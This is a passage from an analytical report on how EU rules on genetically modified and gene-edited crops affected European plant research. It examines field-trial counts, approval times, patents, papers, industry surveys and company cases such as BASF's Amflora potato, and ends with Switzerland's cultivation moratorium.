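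Ricroch counted five trials of CRISPR plants in the EU between January 2015 and June 2020, plus one that combined CRISPR with another technique. The pace has since picked up, and by August 2024 the EU and the United Kingdom together had held about 50 trials since 2016, mostly of potato and maize. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 in Europe by March 2026. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025) gives about 60 authorised in the EU since 2016, or about six a year. Britain, which has relaxed its rules, accounts for most of the rest. Even with gene-edited plants included, the EU starts far fewer field trials than it did in 2001, the low point of the moratorium.

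All the edited plants that Ricroch and colleagues found in recent European trials would fall into category 1 of the new regulation on new genomic techniques. The team suggests that laboratories may be avoiding larger changes because they expect category 2 plants to have trouble reaching the market, or that breeders still prefer older methods for inserting long stretches of DNA. If the first explanation is right, laboratories began choosing plants to suit the regulation before it became law.

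### The American numbers

The United States had more field trials than the EU throughout, and their number did not collapse as the EU's did. American researchers registered over 8,400 trials between 1987 and 2002. In the early 2000s they registered between 900 and 1,100 a year, compared with 61 in the EU in 2001. Allmark puts the more recent US figure at about 1,500 a year.

The two systems count different things, however, because an American researcher notifies again every year, while one European notification can cover several years (2.6 on average in the 1990s). Multiplying European notifications by 2.6 gives about 660 trial-years for the 1998 peak, so the United States was ahead by perhaps 1.5 to 1. For 2001 the European figure is about 160 and the ratio about 6 to 1. For 2022, if the average length still holds, the figure is about 16 and the ratio more than 90 to 1. These estimates are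 rough because a notification can also cover one site or many, but no plausible correction eliminates the change in the ratio.

*Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use*, which reports a British trial of potatoes resistant to a soil worm, compares 730 EU trials with 16,049 American records. The ratio is about 22 to one, but the EU figure covers 2002 to 2009, while the American figure covers everything from the first application to February 2010. Ricroch and colleagues, however, point out that some countries do not regulate certain plants and so never list their trials, and that the United States does not publish all its data on gene-edited crops. American counts are therefore likely to understate recent activity. It is safest to compare each side's trend with its own past.

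### Other causes in the same years

Lheureux and Menrad blame the first fall on the ministers' decision of 1999 and on the European public's rejection of GM food. These causes are hard to separate, since ministers were responding to voters. But trial numbers and opinion polls did not move closely together. In the Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's regular polls, which Ichim collects, support for developing GM food dropped from 50 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 1999, as trials began to fall. Support then fell from 42 per cent in 2002 to 32 per cent in 2005, while trials were recovering. Between 2010 and 2019 the share of people worried about GM ingredients fell from 66 to 27 per cent, and trials nearly disappeared. The surveys offered people lists of different lengths, so the size of that last drop is uncertain. Still, a company would care more about what supermarkets would stock than about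 polls, and the register has no data on supermarkets.

Mergers between companies could also have removed some European trials, since a merged company does not need two sets of trials of much the same herbicide-tolerant maize. DuPont took over the maize breeder Pioneer, and Monsanto took over the biotechnology firm Calgene. By the early 2000s Monsanto, DuPont and Bayer CropScience ran 48 per cent of all American trials. But the merging companies worked on both continents, and the number of American trials held up, so mergers can explain only a small part of the fall in Europe.

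The rules for field trials are a more serious alternative to the deployment gate as an explanation for the falls, because they bind public scientists who never meant to sell anything. The scientists with the potato trial complain that the 2001 directive is as demanding for a small research plot as for a large trial on the way to market. The United Kingdom gave only nine consents between 2002 and 2009. Zimny (2023), in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*, treats these rules as a separate hurdle that also applies to edited plants. Countries apply them very differently. Sweden decides within four months and authorised trials 146 times between 1991 and 2021, according to *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden*, which counts it among the more permissive member states and describes permission in some others as difficult, if not impossible,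 to get. However, the first fall took place before the new directive applied, under trial rules that had been in force throughout the boom, so tighter trial rules did not start it, though they may have worsened the second.

Activists also destroyed trials. Ichim lists a growing number of attacks, and hostility from radical farmers and environmental activists, among the pressures on field research, and cites a 2012 paper by the French biologist Marcel Kuntz on the destruction of public and government experiments. Ricroch and colleagues also mention vandalism as a reason for reticence in some member states. Neither estimates the cost of the damage, but the invented project from the economics of the gate illustrates how vandalism can deter research. Suppose approval is certain, but activists wreck one trial in four and the company repeats the work until a trial survives. The expected cost of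 the trials rises from €20 million to about €26.7 million, the project's value at the start falls from €2.5 million to about minus €0.8 million, and the company never begins the laboratory work. These figures leave out the lost growing season and the price of fences and guards. A public institute is in a worse position, since its grant may end before it can plant again. The register counts wrecked and finished trials alike, and Lheureux and Menrad assumed that everyone who notified a trial had carried it out.

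### Approvals, and the time they took

The EU has approved far more GM plants for import than for cultivation. Ichim counts 4,349 approvals of GM plants worldwide from 1992 to 2018. The EU gave 202 of them: 99 for food, 100 for feed and 3 for cultivation. The number of cultivation approvals depends on the definition used. The three in Ichim's list are all types of maize, while *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* counts two crops, MON 810 maize and Amflora, a starch potato from the German company BASF. The Commission approved the potato in 2010, but an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not followed the correct procedure.

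Ichim also divides the three cultivation approvals by the 2,555 trial notifications from 1991 to 2018 and gets 0.12 per cent. This is a poor measure of the success rate of European research, because many of those trials were done only for science and others supported import applications or sales abroad.

The queue of applications for market approval grew from 13 in October 2002 to 22 in January 2004, even though the number of new trials had already dropped by three-quarters. The economic theory predicts this lag between trials and applications.

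The best-known figures on waiting times come from Smart and co-authors (2016), whose work Allmark summarises. EU applications spent an average of 263 days with the member state that received them, 929 days in risk assessment and 594 days in the political stage. The overall mean was 1,763 days, nearly five years. The averages for the three stages add up to slightly more, presumably because not every application counted towards every average.

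The scientific assessment took more than half the time. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months of declaring an application valid, but it pauses that period when it asks for more data. Validation can also take months. *Assessment of genetically modified maize GA21 × T25* records that EFSA received the file for this maize, which tolerates two herbicides, on 14 November 2016 and declared it valid 101 days later, on 23 February 2017. Syngenta had applied only to import and process the maize.

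The political stage has no American counterpart. It lasts nearly twenty months, which alone is longer than the delay that was enough to stop the hypothetical project before any laboratory work.

For the United States, the mean is 2,467 days, almost two years longer than for the EU, but this doesn't show that the American system is slower. Smart and co-authors decline to test the difference statistically, calling a direct comparison "theoretically flawed". The American count starts with the first field trials, which can take years, while the European one starts when a company submits its application, after the trials. American applications nearly always include cultivation, while most European ones are for import and processing. The European average therefore mostly measures how long it takes to approve a foreign crop for import, and hardly reflects approval times for planting in Europe.

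### Patents

A company can file a patent long before any field trial, so patent counts should include research that never reached one. The United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO 2019) tracked plant biotechnology's share of all patent filings from the United States and from European countries since 1970. The two shares rose roughly in parallel until the late 1990s. From 1997 the American share grew faster, and since 1998 plant biotechnology filings from EU countries have grown no faster than patent filings in general.

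WIPO warns that it is "difficult to say conclusively" whether the moratorium caused the gap. A shorter account on WIPO's website dates the gap to 1995 and the moratorium to the mid-1990s, but the EU approved crops until October 1998. Whether the gap opened in 1995 or 1997, it began before approvals stopped, so the moratorium did not start it. It may have widened the gap, and companies may have anticipated the moratorium, since some governments were blocking approved crops by 1997.

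Causation could also run the other way. WIPO reports an argument by the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman that Europe's agrochemical companies were strong in chemistry and wanted to keep rivals with GM seeds out of their market. If so, weak European patenting and strict European rules would both stem from an industry with more to lose than to gain from the new crops.

Newer patent figures are more mixed. The European Patent Office (EPO) reports in *Insight into plant biotechnology* that applicants from its member states filed 59 per cent of plant biotechnology applications in 2025, their highest share yet. Americans filed 30 per cent and Chinese applicants 2 per cent. The European share of all biotechnology applications was 42 per cent, so Europeans are relatively strong in plants. However, the EPO's membership is wider than the EU, and Switzerland alone supplies 17 per cent of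 the European filings. Applicants also tend to file at home, which favours Europeans at the EPO. Still, the Netherlands and Germany together account for more than half of the European filings. Neither country lets its farmers grow a GM crop, but a patent on a plant gene can earn money in places where such crops are grown, such as Iowa or Brazil.

CRISPR is a more recent test, because the technique arrived in 2012, when Europe's record on GM crops was already clear to investors. Martin-Laffon, Kuntz and Ricroch (2019), in *Worldwide CRISPR patent landscape shows strong geographical biases*, found Europe far behind the United States and China in every sector. In their online summary of the paper, they count 2,072 patent families (a family is one invention, however many countries it is filed in), of which 872 came from the United States and 858 from China. China led in agriculture. For plants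 alone, Ricroch later gave China 60.5 per cent, the United States 26 per cent and Europe 8 per cent. The 17 European patents would be nearer 6 per cent of the 262 that Ricroch reports, so the percentages seem to be based on a smaller total of around 215, but Europe is a distant third on either total.

The three authors attribute this to Europe's GMO bans. Their own data give some reason for doubt, because Europe also trails in medical CRISPR patents, which face no comparable ban. Most of the Chinese patents belong to Chinese owners, and public organisations hold many of them, so China's lead partly reflects a state that spends heavily on crop research and encourages domestic patenting. The pattern has since grown stronger. *Analysis of the Utilization and Prospects of CRISPR-Cas Technology* reports that Chinese research institutes hold 104 of 123 CRISPR patents on maize filed up to March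 2022. The United States is also far behind on that count, although it lets farmers grow edited maize, so a permissive market cannot explain China's lead.

### Papers

Scientific papers are the measure furthest from the market, so the theory implies they should suffer least. Menrad reports an analysis by Thomas Reiss and Iciar Dominguez Lacasa, which found that the output of biotechnology papers grew strongly in every EU member state between 1991 and 2000. The analysis also measured specialisation, the weight each sub-field carried in European research. Plant biotechnology was the only one of seven sub-fields whose weight clearly fell between 1995–96 and 1999–2000. The others included basic biotechnology, diagnostics and therapeutics, and animal and industrial biotechnology.

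Menrad takes this as evidence that legal uncertainty about selling GMOs had weakened the science base, and worries that Europe would lack the knowledge to use a friendlier law if one came. But a paper printed in 1999 reports experiments from perhaps two or three years before, on grants from earlier still, so little of the decline can be a response to ministers stopping approvals in October 1998. It could be a response to the quarrels of 1996 and 1997, or to a shift of money and students towards medicine, which was growing fast. The measure is also relative, so plant biotechnology could decline on it while producing more papers.

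*Use of CRISPR systems in plant genome editing* found only 52 papers from 2014 to 2017 on gene editing in crops for agricultural use. Chinese teams wrote 22, American teams 10 and European teams 9. Europe was much closer to the United States in papers than in patents, which fits the idea that a closed market does more damage the closer research comes to a product. Ricroch and colleagues similarly place Europe among the leaders in gene-editing research but behind in applying it.

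They also examined the collaborations behind 33 papers on field trials of edited plants, published between 2018 and 2023, for signs that European laboratories had moved their trials abroad. They found no general trend, though they report that French researchers and companies have had to take trials to Britain or Argentina. They conclude that most European laboratories either ran no trials or had not yet published them. A sample of 33 papers would miss many trials, particularly those run by companies, which often go unpublished. Still, when public researchers cannot run a field trial at home, it seems likelier that nobody runs it than that it moves abroad.

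### What public funders went on paying for

European governments kept funding plant genetics. WIPO notes that public institutes and universities continued basic research, though the results had little chance of reaching the EU market. Some money also went to questions raised by the dispute over GM crops. In the early 2000s, when there was no commercial planting outside Spain, GM crops were planted in Britain, Germany and Denmark to study how their genes spread, according to Menrad.

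Research was weakest where it led towards a crop. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on genomics and innovation at Edinburgh University, told *Nature Biotechnology* in 2003 that the EU's research programme contained hardly anything to encourage the science of GM crops, because the Commission did not want to put such proposals before the European Parliament. That is one informed observer's view, and budgets would be better evidence. EuropaBio, the industry's trade association, later counted 23 EU-funded projects on agricultural uses of CRISPR by the middle of 2019, worth more than €34 million in total, or about €1.5 million each. They included editing melons for ripening and virus resistance, and cereals for tolerance of drought and other stress. The EU was therefore funding the development of edited crops soon after its Court of Justice had put them under the rules that had largely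 driven GM crops out of European fields.

National funders varied more in their support. In Italy, according to a United States Department of Agriculture report quoted by Ricroch and colleagues, the media debate made it politically unpalatable to support research on biotech crops, and public and private funding for them was gradually cut to zero. Some laboratory work on tomato, olive and grapevine survived. In June 2023 Italy's political groups voted unanimously to allow field trials of plants made with the new techniques. Neither the market rules nor the EU's trial rules had changed by then.

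## What laboratories and companies said and did

A register of field trials does not show whether a company abandoned a project or moved it to Argentina, or why. Surveys and company histories provide some of this information. Most of the people who answered the surveys or issued the press releases disliked the law, so costly actions, such as closing a site or writing off a dossier, are better evidence than statements about what a company might do. Relocation, where work leaves the EU and continues elsewhere, must also be distinguished from cancellation, where nobody does the work. Press coverage often confused the two, and sometimes counted threats to leave as departures.

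### The Commission's survey of 2002

Between February and April 2002, researchers working for the European Commission sent questionnaires to companies, universities and public institutes that were developing GM plants, and interviewed some of them in person. Lheureux and co-authors published the results in 2003, in the study that is also the source of the much-quoted fall in field trials. Menrad, who worked on the study, later tabulated the institutions' answers on whether they had cancelled any GMO research project in the previous four years.

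| Type of institution | Respondents | Had cancelled a project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including other institutions | 165 | 38.8% |

The table's figure of 67.5 per cent must be slightly off, because no whole number of companies out of 28 gives that percentage. Nineteen companies would be 67.9 per cent. Adding the 18 smaller firms that had cancelled projects gives 37 of 61 companies, or 61 per cent. This matches the private-sector figure in the Commission's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003). Some newspapers misreported the other figures. The NZ Herald gave 39 per cent as the share of universities and research institutes that had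 cancelled projects, but that is the share of all respondents. The share for universities and public institutes was 23 per cent (19 of 81).

Companies cancelled far more often than public laboratories, as economic theory predicts when a market closes. Part of the gap may arise because respondents were asked whether they had cancelled any project, and a large company runs more projects than a university group. Suppose every project in Europe had a 10 per cent chance of cancellation over the four years. A company with ten projects would then have a 65 per cent chance of cancelling at least one, and a laboratory with two projects would have a 19 per cent chance, both close to what the survey found. This explains the small companies less well, because they presumably had few projects each, yet more than half had cancelled at least one. Menrad reports that they often gave up because they lacked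 the money and staff to wait.

The survey also has no baseline. Companies routinely drop research projects, and nobody had asked European laboratories the same question about the years before 1998. Menrad looked for comparable American data and found none.

Respondents blamed the law and the market about equally. According to Menrad, 16 to 21 per cent of all respondents marked each of these reasons: an unclear legal situation, unclear and demanding safety tests, and an uncertain market with low acceptance among consumers and farmers. CORDIS puts legal uncertainty at about 22 per cent. If these are shares of all 165 respondents, about 26 to 36 institutions marked each reason, or roughly half of the 64 that had cancelled. Cost and technical feasibility also ranked fairly high, while few respondents mentioned patents, staff or the lack of a partner.

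Public institutes gave different reasons from companies. The *Nature Biotechnology* story on GMWatch reports that they tended to cite a lack of funding and doubtful feasibility, and suggests that political hostility had spread to the people who award grants. That is possible, but university projects also lose funding for common reasons such as doubts about feasibility.

The study is weak evidence of relocation. The Commission's press release stated that large companies had moved research, field trials and commercialisation out of the EU, and the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, warned that scepticism was scaring companies away. But Menrad's table shows only cancellations. Menrad spoke of relocation as still to come, telling the press that companies were more likely to leave the longer the moratorium lasted. Joyce Tait of Edinburgh University said that early-stage research was only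 beginning to go overseas. The trade association EuropaBio was less cautious, using the study to argue in Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report* that Europe must not let plant biotechnology wither.

### Surveys after the 2018 court ruling

The Court of Justice's July 2018 decision to place gene-edited plants under the GMO laws set off another round of surveys. The Wissenschaftlerkreis Grüne Gentechnik (WGG), a German group that promotes agricultural biotechnology, ran the first, questioning 197 researchers across the EU. European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research* reports that nearly 74 per cent expected the ruling to reduce public and private funding for the new breeding methods. The article gives no response rate, and people who answer a campaigning group's questionnaire are probably not typical of their field.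 The researchers also answered within months of the ruling, before any grant round could have confirmed their prediction.

Only 53 per cent of respondents wanted the law changed, and 25 per cent were against, because they feared that reopening it would lead to another twenty-year roadblock. Researchers also told the WGG that they would not run trials of edited crops labelled as GMOs, because they expected activists to destroy the crops. The legal label could therefore stop trials that the authorities would have permitted.

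Research institutions made similar statements. By November 2018, 88 of them had backed a position paper by Dirk Inzé of VIB, a Flemish life-sciences institute, which asked the EU to exempt plants with small edits. The Max Planck Institute for Plant Breeding Research in Cologne said that the ruling would affect basic plant research and hamper field experiments in molecular ecology. These institutions know their own work well, but they were predicting harm.

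The best data come from plant breeders. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports a survey that Euroseeds, the seed industry's European association, conducted among its members from January to May 2020. Petra Jorasch worked for Euroseeds. Of the 62 companies that took part, 33 were direct members, and more than 90 per cent of the direct members involved in breeding replied, so refusals can hardly have skewed that half of the sample. The other 29 came through national seed associations, and the paper gives no response rate for them. About 33 of all 62 companies were small, with a turnover of up to €50 million a year, 23 were medium-sized and six were large.

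About 40 per cent of the small and medium-sized companies said that they had stopped or reduced research with the new techniques after the ruling, as did two of the six large companies (33 per cent). All six large companies, and about 20 per cent of the smaller ones, had shifted their product development towards markets outside the EU. About half of the smaller companies had kept at least some projects at the same level. These shares overlap because a company could give different answers for different crops.

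A company can develop products for another market without moving its laboratory. A breeder in the Netherlands, for example, can edit a maize line for Brazil. Jorasch says that big companies have moved activities out of the EU, and that those with facilities abroad can transfer research and trials easily, but the survey does not report how many jobs or sites moved, or how much money was involved. It found that work to discover what genes do, and to improve the editing tools, was largely unaffected, because it leads to no regulated product. One company reported that it would now use editing only to find and check genes, and no longer to develop varieties with partners.

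Even this basic work suffered in two ways. Breeders often need to grow a plant outdoors to see what a gene does, and several complained that Europe had too little capacity for GM field trials. They also rely on the breeders' exemption, which lets them cross a competitor's commercial variety into their own lines. Once other countries treat edited plants as ordinary ones, a European breeder who uses foreign varieties risks bringing in a plant that is legally a GMO in the EU. Jorasch expects European breeders to avoid some foreign material even for conventional crosses.

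Companies complained mainly about cost and time. Several thought that new vegetable traits were not worth developing under the GMO rules, and that even wheat and rice traits would often fail to repay the expense. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* (Smyth, McHughen and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that regulating edited crops as GMOs adds nine years and 14 million dollars. The delay does more damage than the added expense because it would take about 69 million off the value of the hypothetical trait worth 120 million at launch.

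### Hoechst's insulin plant in Frankfurt

The best-known German case involved a factory and began before the EU had any GMO law. Hoechst, a chemical and pharmaceutical company, had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923. It planned to switch to human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria and applied for its first permit in 1984. According to Williams's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*, the company had once expected full production by the mid-1980s.

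Hoechst's $40 million insulin project had three stages. Bacteria would produce raw material, a second unit would extract a precursor called proinsulin, and a third would turn this into insulin. The authorities approved the second stage, then suspended their approval after several hundred citizens objected and an environmental group submitted a 20-page document. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous". In November 1989 an administrative court in the state of Hesse ordered the company to stop building, though it did not find the plant dangerous. As quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court ruled that nobody could build or run such plants until parliament specifically allowed gene technology.

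The Greens complained in a question to the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the licensing offices lacked the expertise to judge biological safety and had deferred to an advisory committee whose licensing powers nobody had defined. They named the Hoechst permit as the clearest example.

Germany passed a gene technology law in 1990, but Hoechst did not start commercial production of human insulin made by modified bacteria until 1998, about fourteen years after it first applied. Its American competitor Eli Lilly had been selling such insulin since 1982.

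Hoechst's insulin production never left Frankfurt, though people often cite the company as one that Europe's rules drove out. Its successor, Aventis, finished another insulin plant on the site in early 2003 at a cost of €150 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Sanofi, which succeeded Aventis, announced in 2024 that it would spend about €1.3 billion on a new one by 2029, and CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024) reports that around 4,000 of the 6,600 employees there work directly or indirectly on insulin. Once the permits came through, the company had good reason to stay where it had trained staff and decades of experience.

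Hoechst did take some of its research abroad. In 1981, three years before its insulin application, the company committed about 70 million dollars to a new department of molecular biology at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, to gain access to skills it lacked. That money might otherwise have gone to German laboratories, but the permit dispute came too late to have caused the investment. The dispute did cause a long delay, which resulted as much from the lack of a law as from strict regulation. Menrad draws a similar lesson from organic and health foods, where even strict rules have helped innovation as long as they were clear.

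### BASF and the starch potato

The Amflora potato came closer than any other crop to being a European GM product for European farmers. Ordinary potatoes contain two kinds of starch, but makers of paper, yarn and glue want only one and must pay to separate it from the other. Amflora produced almost only the kind they want. In August 1996, a Swedish company that BASF later took over applied for permission to grow it.

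The application stalled during the moratorium and started again under the 2001 directive. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. Ministers deadlocked in 2007, and in July 2008 BASF sued the Commission for failing to act. The dispute was over an antibiotic-resistance gene, which the developers had used as a marker to identify successfully modified cells. EFSA examined the gene again, and the Commission approved the potato on 2 March 2010, more than thirteen years after the first application.

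Farmers in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Germany planted a few hundred hectares of BASF's Amflora potato in the first year. That summer, inspectors found an unapproved BASF potato growing among the Amflora in Swedish fields. In 2011 the planted area fell below 20 hectares.

On 16 January 2012, BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business, BASF Plant Science, from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It closed its sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, and expected to cut about 140 jobs in Europe over two years. The company stopped developing and selling products meant only for cultivation in Europe: Amflora and two other starch potatoes, a potato resistant to late blight, and a wheat resistant to fungal disease. It kept its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin.

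BASF gave a commercial reason. Stefan Marcinowski, the board member in charge, said it made no business sense to invest in products for Europe alone, because most consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology. The company had an interest in blaming regulators, yet it named consumers and farmers before politicians. It first said it would continue with the approvals already under way, but in January 2013 it dropped its remaining potato applications, citing regulatory uncertainty and the threat of activists destroying fields.

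A court annulled Amflora's approval on 13 December 2013, almost two years after BASF had given up on the potato. Hungary had brought the case, and the judges found that the Commission had changed its draft decision after EFSA's second opinion without sending it back to the committee of national officials. The ruling showed other companies that even a completed approval was not secure.

The move to Raleigh fits the economic prediction well. BASF cancelled the crops that only Europeans would have bought, and moved management of its maize and soybean work closer to the farmers who would plant those crops. But BASF would have had a good reason to strengthen its American base even under friendlier European rules, because since 2007 it had been developing higher-yielding and drought-tolerant crops with Monsanto, whose seed business was centred on the Americas.

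### Monsanto and the European seed breeders

In July 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending applications to grow GM crops in the EU, which covered five types of maize, a soybean and a sugar beet. José Manuel Madero, who ran its European business, said the company saw no commercial prospect for them. Monsanto kept its application to renew MON 810 maize and continued to seek approval to import GM grain. It also planned to invest several hundred million dollars in Europe over the following decade to expand its conventional seed business.

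Some companies held back products that they could legally sell. Syngenta voluntarily limited the supply of seed for its approved insect-resistant maize in Spain until the EU lifted the moratorium. Menrad puts the resulting area at 20,000 to 25,000 hectares a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of Spain's maize. The area rose to 32,000 hectares in 2003 without any change in the law or the crop.

After the 2018 ruling, several breeders described their plans to *European Biotechnology*:

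- KWS, a German company and the world's largest supplier of sugar beet seed, said that it would direct its development of edited crops to markets outside the EU. Its headquarters and main research centre remained at Einbeck in Lower Saxony. KWS already had a research centre in St. Louis and had sold GM beet in America for a decade.
- HZPC, the largest trader in seed potatoes and a Dutch company, announced that it would move its CRISPR research out of the EU. Its conventional breeding stayed in Friesland.
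- Rijk Zwaan, a Dutch vegetable breeder, said that it would not use CRISPR to develop varieties but would continue to use it in research.
- MusaRadix, a spin-off from VIB, was using targeted mutation to breed bananas resistant to two fungal diseases for African farmers. It lost a venture capital deal worth €1 million and a commercial partner, because the farmers sold much of their harvest to Europe, where approval would have cost at least another €20 million. The company and its partner KeyGene said that they would carry on.

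KWS and Bayer developed a herbicide-tolerant sugar beet by selecting natural mutants from cell cultures, a method the GMO rules do not cover. European farmers have been able to buy the seed for several years, and it gives them much the same benefit as the GM beet that KWS sells in America. In this case, the European rules affected the breeding method more than the product.

Garlich von Essen, then head of the European Seed Association (now Euroseeds), said in an interview that a number of companies had promised to relocate their advanced breeding programmes, and that others would follow if the rules stayed the same. He named no companies in the part excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Plant breeders will move CRISPR gene-editing programs out of EU*.

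| Case | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hoechst insulin, 1984–1998 | Production started many years late and stayed in Frankfurt | Delay |
| BASF Plant Science, 2012 | Headquarters to Raleigh, two sites closed, about 140 European jobs cut | Relocation |
| BASF potatoes and wheat, 2012–2013 | Development stopped and applications dropped | Cancellation |
| Monsanto, 2013 | Seven applications to grow crops withdrawn | Cancellation |
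| Rijk Zwaan, 2018 | No edited varieties, but research continued | Cancellation of development only |
| KWS, 2018 | Edited crops developed for other markets | Change of market |
| HZPC, 2018 | Said it would move its CRISPR research | Announced relocation |
| MusaRadix, 2018 | Lost investor and partner, project continued | Loss of funding |
| Unnamed breeders | Promised to leave | Threat |

BASF's move is the only one reported with a date, places and a number of jobs. HZPC's announcement was specific enough to take seriously, but it concerned one technique within a larger breeding programme. The small companies mostly had no foreign site, so a project whose products they could not sell in Europe was more likely to end than to move abroad. Jorasch makes the same point about the breeders in the 2020 survey, most of which sell mainly within the EU. Large companies can keep developing edited crops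 elsewhere and bring them back if the law changes, which would give them a head start over the European firms that had to wait.

### Europe's share of agricultural research

Smyth and colleagues write that Europe's share of the world's investment in agricultural research and development fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than a tenth by 2013. They conclude that Europe's regulatory framework drove billions of euros elsewhere.

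Their source is Phillips McDougall, a consultancy that tracks the pesticide and seed industries. The figures appear to come from its 2013 study for the European Crop Protection Association, the pesticide makers' lobby, on chemical pesticide research and the European market's place in it. If so, they measure spending on a different technology. They would also be poor evidence of where laboratories are, because a company can develop a fungicide in Germany for Brazilian soybeans. Europe had meanwhile tightened its pesticide laws, which could account for a fall even if the GMO rules had no effect.

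Even if the numbers are right, Europe's share could also have fallen because spending grew elsewhere. If Europe's spending had not changed, spending in the rest of the world would have had to grow to four and a half times its starting level, or by nearly 9 per cent a year for eighteen years, to reduce Europe's share from a third to a tenth. If spending elsewhere tripled, Europe's must have fallen by a third. If it only doubled, Europe's must have fallen by more than half. A drop in share this large probably includes some real decline in spending, but the share alone does not show the size of that decline, and certainly not its cause.

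Later papers have repeated the idea, citing earlier ones. *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada*, for example, states that regulatory uncertainty in the EU led multinationals to relocate much of their agricultural research, and cites Stuart Smyth's earlier work.

Alan Raybould of Edinburgh University replied to Smyth and colleagues in the same journal with *Improving the politics of biotechnological innovations in food security* (2021). Raybould accepts their evidence that GM crops raise yields and does not dispute their investment figures, but disagrees about the remedy. Smyth and colleagues want to take politics out of approvals. Raybould answers that this is impossible, because deciding which risks and benefits matter is a political choice. European politicians have avoided that choice by asking for more data, and some applications for cultivation had been pending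 for more than twenty years. Raybould argues that companies will invest once political leaders say openly what they want from the technology and set criteria that an applicant can meet. On this account, the problem with the system BASF and Monsanto left was that no amount of evidence led to a decision, rather than that it was strict.

### Mergers, shoppers and lobbyists

Companies merged repeatedly during the years when European plant biotechnology was shrinking. Hoechst broke itself up in July 1997 to concentrate on drugs and agriculture, as Jungle World reported at the time, and in 1999 it merged with the French company Rhône-Poulenc to form Aventis, with headquarters in Strasbourg. Hoechst's head office left Frankfurt because of this merger, not because of the insulin permits. Novartis and AstraZeneca merged their farm businesses into Syngenta in 2000. Bayer agreed to buy Aventis's crop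 division in 2001 and completed the purchase in June 2002, shortly after the Commission's survey ended. Several of the large companies that reported cancelled projects were therefore combining two research programmes at the time, and some of the cancelled projects were probably duplicates.

A more recent example has the same problem. Smyth and colleagues write that immediately after the 2018 ruling, BASF and Bayer announced that they were moving their genome-editing research out of the EU. But seven weeks before the ruling, Bayer had completed its purchase of Monsanto, one of the world's largest crop research organisations, based in St. Louis. Bayer would have done much of its editing there in any case. BASF had moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012.

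Mergers explain why companies closed laboratories better than they explain which ones they closed. A merged company choosing between sites on both sides of the Atlantic has a good reason to close the one in a market where it cannot sell the product. Regulation may also have contributed to the mergers, since a long and costly approval process favours companies that can spread its cost over many countries. Raybould notes that a handful of multinationals do most of the product development. Ely, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The possible deregulation of certain GMOs in the EU*, a study paid for by the Greens/EFA group, blame patents instead. They argue that patents on gene sequences made it profitable for a few agrochemical companies to buy up the seed industry, and that looser European rules would speed up this process and reduce the variety of research. The two explanations are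 compatible, and both imply fewer independent European breeders.

Consumer rejection is a stronger rival explanation than mergers. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that the EU had cleared more than 60 GM crops for import as food or feed, yet shops in most member states sold almost no food with a GM label. Food companies could have sold these products but chose not to. From 1996, British shoppers bought a purée made from GM tomatoes that was clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals. Supermarkets withdrew it in 1999 as public opinion turned, though no authority had banned it. A company that watched this happen had reason to stop developing GM foods for Europe whether or not ministers resumed approvals. The approval delays may also have contributed to the boycott, since they suggested to voters that something was wrong with GM food.

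Everyone who reported on the damage also had something to gain from reporting it. Seed companies and their associations wanted looser rules, and the research commissioner wanted the moratorium to end. *New Plant Breeding Techniques Under Food Security Pressure and Lobbying* notes that opponents of GM food gain too, through donations, membership fees and publicly funded programmes. The breeders' answers could still be true, but many were predictions, and the new EU regulation will soon test some of them. In the 2020 survey, all the large companies, 86 per cent of the medium-sized ones and nearly 70 per cent of the small ones said they would invest in edited plants if the EU treated these as conventional varieties. From July 2028 the EU will treat edited plants in category 1 almost that way. Herbicide-tolerant plants will remain outside that category, but herbicide tolerance made up only about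 5 per cent of the breeding goals the companies named.

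## Comparisons with Switzerland, England and medical biotechnology

In the EU, GM crops faced a closed market, strict trial rules, vandalism and wary shoppers all at once, so it is hard to tell how much damage each one did. Switzerland, England and the drug industry each faced a different mix of these pressures.

### Switzerland's ban on planting

Switzerland is outside the EU and makes its own laws on gene technology. In 2005 its voters accepted a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs until the end of 2030. The ban does not apply to field trials or to the sale of GM food and feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal expert committee on biosafety (EFBS). The EU reached a similar result through deadlocked votes, but Switzerland wrote it into law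 with an end date.

The Swiss government also paid for research during the ban. In 2005 it asked the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) to run a programme, known as NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. SNSF's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* lists a budget of 12 million francs and a research period from 2007 to 2011. The projects covered effects on the environment and health, economics, public attitudes, and whether GM and conventional crops could coexist on small Swiss farms. In 2008 the government decided to seek a three-year extension of the ban so that the scientists could finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*.

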